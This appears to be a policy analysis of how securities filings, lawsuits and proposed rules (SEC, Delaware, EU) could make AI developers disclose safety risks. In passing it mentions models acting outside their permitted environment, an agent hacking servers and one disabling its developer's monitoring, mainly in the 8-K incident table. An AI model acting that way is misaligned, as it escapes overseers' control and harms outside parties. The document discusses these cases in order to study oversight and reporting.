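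In July 2024 the *Washington Post* reported that whistleblowers had made a similar complaint to the SEC about OpenAI. They alleged that its agreements required staff to give up their right to awards and to get the company's consent before disclosing confidential information to federal authorities. They also objected to clauses that barred criticism of the company, with no exception for reports to the SEC. They asked the SEC to investigate, fine OpenAI and make it inform employees of their rights.

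OpenAI replied that its whistleblower policy protected such disclosures and that it had already removed the ban on criticism from its departure terms. It made that change in May, after journalists revealed that former employees who refused to sign could lose shares they had earned. Senator Charles Grassley wrote to Sam Altman in August asking for proof that the agreements had changed. No SEC charge against OpenAI over the agreements is publicly known.

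The complaint concerned whether anyone could find out if OpenAI's safety claims were false, which made it useful even without a penalty. It did not allege that any of the claims were false. Rule 21F-17 is easier to enforce than most rules in this area, because the SEC can read an agreement and see whether it contains a forbidden clause. But the rule protects only reports to the SEC, so an employee who gives the same document to a journalist may still be breaking a contract.

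### Other uses of a filing

A filing can be useful in court even when nobody thinks it is false. In November 2026, four nonprofit groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX in San Francisco under California's law against unfair competition. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) quotes the warning about uninsurable catastrophes from Anthropic's amended prospectus.

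The groups cite the warning as an admission that the danger is real. Because they want a court order, they don't have to show that a share price fell. But under California law they must show that they themselves lost money or property. The case is too new to show whether judges will give the prospectus much weight, but it gives developers' lawyers a reason to prefer milder warnings.

State governments also don't need to be investors to act. Florida sued OpenAI and Altman in June 2026 over ChatGPT's safety, after opening a separate criminal investigation into the chatbot's possible role in a 2025 mass shooting, according to RTTNews' *Florida Takes Legal Action Against OpenAI and Sam Altman Over ChatGPT Safety*. OpenAI says ChatGPT gave the suspect only factual information from public sources. A state can bring such a case against a private company that has never filed anything with the SEC.

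A member of Congress can send a company questions, but the letter does not oblige it to answer. Representative Greg Casar wrote to Anthropic on 10 August about cybersecurity incidents it had disclosed in July. Casar (2026) called the reply insufficient because Anthropic had not released its logs or said how often the models it used internally had acted outside their permitted environment. Anthropic was answering questions about real incidents two months before it warned in its prospectus that AI systems "could" take harmful actions independently.

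### Whether lawsuits make filings more honest

The threat of liability gives companies a reason to check what they write. Pao and colleagues, partners at a law firm that advises companies, recommend recording the factual basis for every claim about AI before making it. They also want the staff who report to AI regulators and the staff who write to investors to review statements together. If SpaceX had followed this advice in the Grok example, someone would have compared the sentence with the March test and changed it. Outsiders would not have heard about the correction, so a count of lawsuits understates how much the law achieves.

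The same lawyers advise companies to watch for words such as "all", "every" and "fully", and to choose plain, non-technical language that is harder to test against a definition. SpaceX could protect itself just as well by replacing "has blocked" with puffery such as "takes the safety of its users seriously". That would remove any false claim about the blocks from the prospectus, along with any useful information about them. Mowshowitz describes prospectuses as mostly boilerplate that nobody will read, but adds that "the parts that count still count".

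Shareholder suits also tend to come late. The companies in CRA's sample had lost a median of 58% of their peak market value by the end of the period covered by the suit, and that period typically lasted about a year. The losses are this large partly because lawyers are usually paid a share of what they recover and choose their cases accordingly. If a false safety claim never affects the share price, they have nothing to recover. The price might even rise if investors took news that the claim was false as a sign that a model was more powerful than they had thought.

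When shareholders do win, the company and its insurers pay. People harmed by the model receive none of the money unless they own shares, and investors who still hold the stock bear part of the cost.

Companies therefore have the strongest incentive to be accurate in precise prospectus statements, where intent does not matter, and about dangers that would quickly drive customers away. The incentive is weakest for a near miss that nobody outside the company has noticed, because shareholders have no loss to claim for and SEC staff have no reason to ask about it. An employee is the only person likely to start any of these processes in that case.

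## What filings leave out, and proposals to change the rules

Some AI developers file nothing, and those that do file can obey every disclosure rule and still tell the public little about how dangerous their models are. Congress wrote the rules for investors, so companies must disclose a danger only to the extent that it could cost investors money. Companies can also withhold details that would help rivals or attackers, and they have legal reasons to be guarded.

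### Harm beyond the company's value

Shareholders cannot lose more than they have invested. Suppose a developer worth $1.75 trillion, roughly Anthropic's value after its first day of trading, causes $5 trillion of damage. Even if the courts order it to pay for everything, its shareholders lose at most $1.75 trillion, and other people bear the remaining $3.25 trillion.

| Damage | Most that shareholders can lose | Least that other people bear |
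| --- | --- | --- |
| $0.5 trillion | $0.5 trillion | Nothing |
| $1.75 trillion | $1.75 trillion | Nothing |
| $5 trillion | $1.75 trillion | $3.25 trillion |
| $20 trillion | $1.75 trillion | $18.25 trillion |

The last three disasters would cost shareholders the same amount, so someone who invests only in this company has no financial reason to ask which of them its models might cause.

The victims would probably do worse than the table suggests. Most of a developer's market value reflects expected future profits, and a disaster would destroy much of that value before anyone could collect it. Anthropic had only about $131 billion on hand in October.

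The limit on shareholders' losses can also reduce what a developer will spend on safety. If the $5 trillion disaster has a 1% chance of happening, a safeguard that prevents it saves society $50 billion on average but saves shareholders only $17.5 billion. A developer run purely for its shareholders would not pay $30 billion for that safeguard. FASB's abandoned 2008 proposal on remote but severe losses would not have helped, because it also covered only losses to the company.

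Many shareholders do have a reason to care about the whole $5 trillion, because they own a small piece of almost every large company. If an AI disaster damaged the economy, an index fund would lose money on its other holdings. Selling its Anthropic shares would not prevent that loss, so the information would help it mainly in voting and in putting pressure on managers. But it could not outvote Anthropic's founders on most matters put to shareholders, because a company organised by the co-founders has 50.1% of the votes on them, according to the cover of Anthropic's prospectus.

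When a harm costs less than the developer is worth, the main problem is that the developer may never have to pay for it. For example, the Philadelphia police spent time on a false tip from one of Anthropic's models, but the cost of that time does not appear in Anthropic's accounts.

### The Public Risk Statement

One proposal is to give the public a separate risk document. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, calculates that risk factors make up about 30% of the prospectus. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, puts Meta's risk section at 15,600 words. Anthropic's section mentions job losses and rogue agents, but only as possible costs to Anthropic.

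Chakravorti, a dean at Tufts University's Fletcher School, wants Anthropic to file a second document, which he calls a Public Risk Statement, about how its products could harm everyone else. He would draw on a register of 103 AI risks that he compiled with the charity Oxfam. His examples of people the prospectus leaves out include someone in the Netherlands whom a fraud-detection algorithm wrongly flagged, a Polish doctor whose skills declined from relying on an algorithm, and a Kenyan worker who had to label traumatic material.

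These examples show that AI can hurt people who never chose to use it, but they reveal little about Anthropic. Amnesty International wrote about the Dutch case in 2021, before Anthropic had released a model, and the Kenyan case comes from a report about OpenAI's suppliers. A Public Risk Statement that covered AI in general would have the same weakness as a boilerplate risk factor, because any developer could sign it.

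Chakravorti's more useful suggestion is that the statement should explain who is supposed to check an AI system's work and whether they have the time, records and authority to overrule it. He found that the prospectus mentions overreliance on AI once and never mentions the loss of human skills. If a developer wrote that its customers' reviewers spend an average of four minutes on each decision, those customers could confirm or deny it.

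The statement would directly address harm to others and cost little to produce. A developer's own lawyers would probably oppose it, because the people it lists as hurt by the developer's products might sue.

### What Delaware already requires

Chakravorti's argument rests partly on Anthropic's status as a public benefit corporation. The Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* requires such a company to send its shareholders a statement at least every two years on how it has served its stated purpose and the people its conduct materially affects. The statement must include the board's objectives, its standards for measuring progress, "objective factual information" about the results, and an assessment of the company's success.

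This goes further than securities law, which does not require companies to assess their effects on outsiders. But the board chooses the objectives and the standards, and the company does not have to publish the statement or have anyone check it unless its own charter or bylaws require it.

The people affected also cannot enforce the company's duty to consider them, since directors owe them no duty under the statute. Only shareholders can sue over how the board balances profit against its other obligations, and in a listed company they need 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. Two million dollars is about one-millionth of a company worth $1.75 trillion, so most pension funds could qualify. Shareholders would still have trouble winning, because informed and disinterested directors are protected unless their decision was one that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would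 approve".

Anthropic does more than the law requires by publicly releasing its *Public Benefit Report* (2026), and it plans to publish one every year. The report assesses the company against five goals, the first of which is that "the technical problems of AI safety are solved". It ends with a commentary from the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic and can elect most of its directors. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body, and notes that the founders and employees together can overrule it.

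Chakravorti complains that Anthropic's disclosures about its public benefit describe effort instead of results. The report's foreword does give some results, such as the more than 33,000 serious flaws that security staff used Claude to find in widely used software. A report that made up for what the filings omit would need equally specific figures for harm, such as the number of attacks in which criminals used Claude.

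### Secrecy

Companies must attach their most important contracts to their filings, but they can redact parts of them, and since 2019 have not needed the SEC's permission in advance. Under Item 601 of Regulation S-K, a company may remove a term if it is not material and the company treats it as private. The company must mark each redaction, and SEC staff can ask to see the full text.

The redacted terms could matter for safety. A contract for rented computers might specify who must protect a developer's model weights and how quickly the building's owner must report a break-in. A contract with a government department might list uses of the model that the developer forbids. Marked redactions are still better for readers than the unmarked omission of a test result from a risk factor, because they show where something is missing. A company that redacts a term is also claiming that the term is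 immaterial, and shareholders could challenge that claim if the term later proved important.

Some secrecy is justified. A developer that explained how testers got past its weapons filters would help the next attacker, and companies can leave technical details out of their cybersecurity reports for the same reason. Protecting trade secrets is a weaker reason when public safety is at stake, but Anthropic used it to justify most of its cuts to METR's reports. In many cases a developer could publish a result without the method. For example, it could disclose that outsiders got past its filters in 3 of 200 attempts without explaining how they did it.

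Indemnify AI's *Comment on IAC Recommendation Regarding the Disclosure of Artificial Intelligence's Impact* (2026) goes further by proposing that the SEC ask each business for a dollar estimate of the risk from its use of AI, with a short note on the method. Investors could compare the figures, and nobody would have to reveal prompts or training data. Indemnify AI may gain from such a rule, since it offers to help the SEC develop ways to calculate the figures.

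A dollar estimate might work for a bank that uses AI to approve loans, because the bank can count its past mistakes, but it would be much less reliable for a catastrophe. A developer that put the yearly chance of a $200 billion loss at 1% would report an expected loss of $2 billion, while one that put it at 0.1% would report $200 million, and no outsider could tell which was right. The estimate would also leave out any damage beyond what the company could pay.

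### Candour

Anthropic warns investors in its prospectus that its public statements about the risks of AI "may be used against us in litigation", according to Chakravorti. Less than a month after the prospectus appeared, four nonprofit groups quoted an amended version of it in their lawsuit against the company and its rivals.

Suppose two developers both privately believe that their models have a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe. One publishes the figure, and the other writes only that AI "could cause serious harm". If each later causes an accident, the first developer's victims can cite its published estimate as an admission, while the second's victims have to look for evidence of what it believed. The law therefore exposes the franker developer to greater legal risk, even though the danger is the same.

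Vague wording does not fully protect the second developer. If a lawsuit gets past its early stages, the plaintiffs can demand internal documents and may find the 5% figure in an email. Investors could then argue that the company had told them a half-truth. But many cases end before plaintiffs can demand those documents.

The SEC's leaders have discussed two ways to make risk factors shorter and less defensive. Jones Day's *SEC Outlines 2026 Disclosure Reform Priorities* (2026) reports that in February, chairman Paul Atkins and James Moloney, who heads the division that reviews filings, suggested a standard list of baseline risks or a safe harbor from liability. A standard list could help readers if companies then had to write only about risks specific to them. But if the list included "AI may cause harm", a developer might treat the subject as covered.

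A safe harbor's effect on candour would depend on its conditions. If it covered every warning, companies could keep their boilerplate with less risk of being sued over it. Limiting it to warnings with dates, test results or probabilities would give developers a reason to publish those details. Shareholders' lawyers would probably oppose either version, because both would make it harder to sue.

### Private and foreign developers

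None of this applies to a developer that does not file. *Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure* (Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues, 2025), a Social Science Research Council paper, proposes making it much harder to stay private. The proposal would count the investors behind a special purpose vehicle, a company set up to pool people's money, instead of treating the vehicle as one shareholder. It would also count more employees who own shares. A company would have to register if it had more than 250 shareholders or had raised more than a set amount privately, for example $1 billion over its lifetime.

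OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together raised over $50 billion from venture capital in 2025, and each would easily have passed a limit of that size. Since the paper appeared, Anthropic and xAI's owner have gone public without any change in the law, which supports the argument that developers will eventually need more money than private investors can supply. But developers can choose when to go public. OpenAI postponed its listing partly for safety reasons, at a time when outsiders would most want to read its filings.

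The cost would fall mostly on companies unconnected to frontier models, since a $1 billion limit would apply to any large start-up. Atkins instead wants more companies to choose to go public. He told the SEC's Investor Advisory Committee that one of his top priorities was to make being a public company "an attractive proposition for more firms" (Atkins (2025), in *Remarks At The Investor Advisory Committee Meeting*). If he succeeds, more developers may file, but each will probably have to disclose less.

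Neither approach would apply to DeepSeek, or to Zhipu and MiniMax, which are listed in Hong Kong. Even foreign companies with shares in New York, such as Alibaba, follow lighter rules. Deloitte's *SEC Proposes Optional Semiannual Reporting for Public Companies* notes that they do not file Form 10-Q, and they do not file Form 8-K either. The SEC can reasonably answer that its job is to protect investors in American markets, and that laws on AI products are a better way to regulate a model whose owner sells no shares in those markets.

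### An AI section in the annual report

On 4 December 2025 the SEC's Investor Advisory Committee, which Congress created to advise the agency, voted 14 to 2, with two abstentions, for new guidance on AI disclosure (SEC, *Minutes of the Meeting on December 4, 2025*, 2025). The committee wanted companies to define what they mean by "artificial intelligence", explain how, if at all, their boards oversee it, and report its material effects on their operations and customers.

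The SEC's Investor Advisory Committee had found that companies' disclosures were hard to compare. According to Crowell & Moring's *Investor Advisory Committee Recommends SEC Disclosure Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the committee cited figures showing that about 60% of S&P 500 companies regarded AI as a material risk, but only 40% provided AI-related disclosures and 15% disclosed anything about board oversight.

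Atkins rejected the idea the same day, arguing that existing rules already require companies to disclose anything material about AI and that the SEC should "resist the temptation to adopt prescriptive disclosure requirements for every 'new thing'". The D&O Diary's *SEC Investor Advisory Committee Recommends AI-Related Disclosure Guidelines* (2025) reports that another commissioner, Hester Peirce, worried that companies would set up unnecessary AI committees just to have something to disclose. Caroline Crenshaw, the only Democratic commissioner, called the recommendation "very helpful" in her *Remarks at the Meeting of the Investor Advisory Committee* (2025), but she was about to leave the SEC. Atkins repeated his position in 2026, according to Gunderson Dettmer's *SEC Chair Outlines AI Vision in First Dedicated Address*.

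The recommendation would do little to help anyone check a safety claim, because the committee was thinking mainly of companies that use AI, such as airlines that set fares with it. The D&O Diary criticised the recommendation for covering the effects of using AI but not expressly the risks. Anthropic could comply by defining AI, naming a board committee and describing how Claude had changed its business, without mentioning any safety tests.

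The changes would at least be cheap. Ervine (2025), in *SEC Investor Advisory Committee*, explains that the committee preferred to add its questions to existing parts of the annual report and allowed for up to a year to prepare.

Strauss and colleagues want a separate section in the 10-K. A company would have to explain how it tests and monitors its AI systems, what it does when something goes wrong, who is responsible, and which suppliers it depends on. It would tag the main facts so that software could compare them between companies. This would be more useful to outsiders because a sentence such as "we test every model before release" would appear in a document that the company's executives have to certify. But companies have met the requirements of the closest existing model, Item 106 on cybersecurity, with very similar descriptions of their committees. An AI section would need to require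 results as well as procedures to avoid the same problem.

### A Form 8-K item for AI incidents

Strauss and colleagues also propose adding an item to Form 8-K for AI incidents, modelled on Item 1.05. They examined 7,856 AI-related 8-K filings by 1,741 companies between November 2022 and September 2025. Most concerned business deals and financial results, and few mentioned safety. A small OpenAI model classified about 67% of the filings with enough text as positive in tone and 18% as negative.

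The study shows that Form 8-K is not currently a good source on AI safety. The study is weaker evidence that companies hide bad news about AI, because they also use the form to announce contracts and product launches, which are naturally positive. The largest developers made few of the filings, with 14 from Amazon, 12 from Meta and 10 from Microsoft.

Under the proposal, a company would report an incident if AI had a meaningful effect on its operations, customers, legal compliance or financial results. Because courts and investors already understand business effects, the researchers chose them over what they call "abstract capabilities". But this choice would exclude most of the incidents of 2026.

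Another rule could use a fixed threshold, like the one for environmental penalties, regardless of materiality. The last column of the table is based on a rule requiring a developer to report any unauthorised action by its models on someone else's computers or against its own monitoring.

| Event | Item 1.05 today | Item based on business effects | Item with fixed triggers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
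| A faulty model makes a bank misprice its loans badly | No | Yes, by the bank | No |
| An agent breaks into another company's server, leading to a costly lawsuit | Usually not | Yes | Yes |
| An agent breaks into a server and does little damage | No | No | Yes |
| An agent switches off its developer's monitoring, with no loss | Rarely | No | Yes |

Unlike Item 1.05 and the researchers' version, fixed triggers would expose near misses. But a developer running millions of agents might have to report hundreds of trivial events, each within four business days. Requiring an immediate report only for serious cases, and a table of the rest in each quarterly report, would reduce this burden.

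Strauss and colleagues think the cybersecurity rule has worked and that companies now disclose incidents faster and in a more comparable form. This is too optimistic, since only 29 companies had used Item 1.05 by May 2026. The banking associations that want to abolish that item would presumably oppose a second such item, and Atkins's objection to rules for every new thing applies to it too.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), a bill in Congress, would require developers to report near misses to the Secretary of Commerce, even when only luck prevented serious harm, for example because a user lacked the skill or intention to cause it. Developers would have seven days to report and could face penalties of up to $2 million per violation for each day they failed to do so, according to PolicyRisk's *AI Incident Reporting Act*. The bill would protect the reports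 from public disclosure. This might make developers more candid, but, as with the state incident laws, outsiders would have no record to compare with a filing.

### Europe's sustainability reports

The European Union has the only large reporting system that directly requires companies to report the harm they do to others. Its Corporate Sustainability Reporting Directive uses "double materiality", under which a company must report both how social and environmental problems affect its finances and how its business affects people and the environment. The reporting standards cover consumers, local communities and workers in the supply chain. The last group could include Chakravorti's Kenyan worker.

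The original standards also required companies to give severity priority over likelihood when assessing possible harms to human rights, whereas FASB's US accounting rule lets a company ignore a loss of any size if its likelihood is remote.

The EU has since narrowed the directive. In April 2025 it gave another two years to most companies that had not started reporting. In February 2026 it limited the reporting duty to companies with more than 1,000 employees and more than €450 million in yearly revenue. Groups based outside the EU must report if they have more than €450 million in revenue there and a European subsidiary or branch with more than €200 million in revenue. Their first reports will cover 2028 and appear in 2029. The reports will concentrate on the group's effects on others, which US filings leave out.

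Alphabet, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta are far above these limits, and Anthropic probably is too. Its revenue was running at $5 billion a year when it settled with the authors in 2025, so a European share of 10% would have been about $500 million, and its revenue has grown a great deal since. OpenAI is probably covered as well, because the rule depends on sales, not on whether a company has listed its shares. The directive could therefore reach a developer that publishes nothing in the United States.

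The reports may not reveal much about AI safety. The standards were not written for frontier models, and each company assesses which of its effects are material. A developer might write far more about its data centres' electricity use than about weapons. Collecting the information and paying for an outside check will be expensive, which is one reason many European companies wanted the rules cut. The US government also objected, and in a joint trade statement in August 2025 the EU promised to try to keep the directive from unduly restricting transatlantic trade.

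### Outside assurance

Outside reviewers could help most when developers keep information secret, because they can read what the public cannot. They could provide assurance, a signed professional opinion on whether a statement is correct. For example, a reviewer could certify that a developer ran the tests it described, on the dates it gave, and reported all the results. This would catch a developer that left out an alarming result, though nobody could honestly certify that a model is safe.

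Cost would not be a serious obstacle for a large developer. METR's study of Anthropic's research took about two and a half full-time staff eleven weeks, roughly half a year's work for one person. Even at $1 million a year per specialist, it would have cost about $500,000. Finding enough qualified people who do not depend on the developers for work would be harder. Reviewers would also need an agreed standard and some protection from liability if their opinions appeared in a prospectus.

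At least one developer supports compulsory review. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* calls for independent evaluation of the most powerful models and for penalties tied to a developer's global revenue. A framework the company published in June adds that complying with such a federal law should not give developers immunity under state law (Anthropic, 2026). Anthropic's commitments about its own reports are weaker. In February it promised only to "work towards a practice of" comprehensive public review, as quoted by thezvi. A company may reasonably want its competitors to face the same burdens, but until a law requires such review, Anthropic can decide how much its reviewers see.

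### The SEC's moves to reduce disclosure

Any proposal that depends on the SEC faces an agency that is moving to reduce disclosure requirements. Chair Atkins opened his review of Regulation S-K by asking how to avoid "compelling the disclosure of immaterial information" (*Statement by Chair Atkins on Reforming Regulation S-K*, 2026). Item 106 is the obvious model for an AI section, but Commissioner Mark Uyeda has suggested simplifying it, according to Mondaq's *SEC Soliciting Comments on Potential Deregulation of Public Company Disclosures*. Strauss and colleagues also cited the SEC's 2024 climate rules as a precedent, but the agency has since proposed to withdraw them in its *Rescission of Climate-Related Disclosure Rules* (2026).

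Shareholders may also lose a way to ask for information. In September, the SEC moved to scrap its rules on shareholder proposals (Beyoud, 2026, *SEC moves to scrap rules on shareholder proxy proposals*). These rules let investors make a company put a question to a vote at its annual meeting, such as whether it should publish a report on its use of AI. Because of the founders' majority, such a proposal could not pass at Anthropic without their support, but the company would still have to answer it publicly.

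The plan for half-yearly reports has met the most resistance. Tzachi Zach, an accounting professor at Ohio State University, had tracked more than 170,000 original comment letters by 8 August and found that 99.5% opposed the plan, according to MLex's *US SEC plan to cut company filings met with flood of protests*. The opponents include the CFA Institute, which represents investment professionals, and the Investment Adviser Association. *SEC's quarterly reporting retreat meets an investor revolt* (Almazora, 2026) reports their warning that the plan would widen gaps in information. The SEC is not bound by the number of letters. The comment periods on this plan and the related proposals had closed by September, according to Cahill's *SEC Proposed Rules Would Overhaul Public Company Reporting* (2026). There was no sign of a final rule by early December.

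Strauss and colleagues suggest that companies allowed to report less often should have to report important events more fully. The SEC has proposed the less frequent reporting without the fuller reporting of events. If it adopts the plan and Anthropic opts in, Anthropic might file its half-yearly report in mid-August 2027 and have one of its agents break into a hospital's computers the next day. With quarterly reports, investors could expect the next scheduled filing in mid-November. With half-yearly reports, the next would be the annual report, due at the end of February 2028, or a month later if the SEC also adopts its proposed slower deadlines for newly listed companies.
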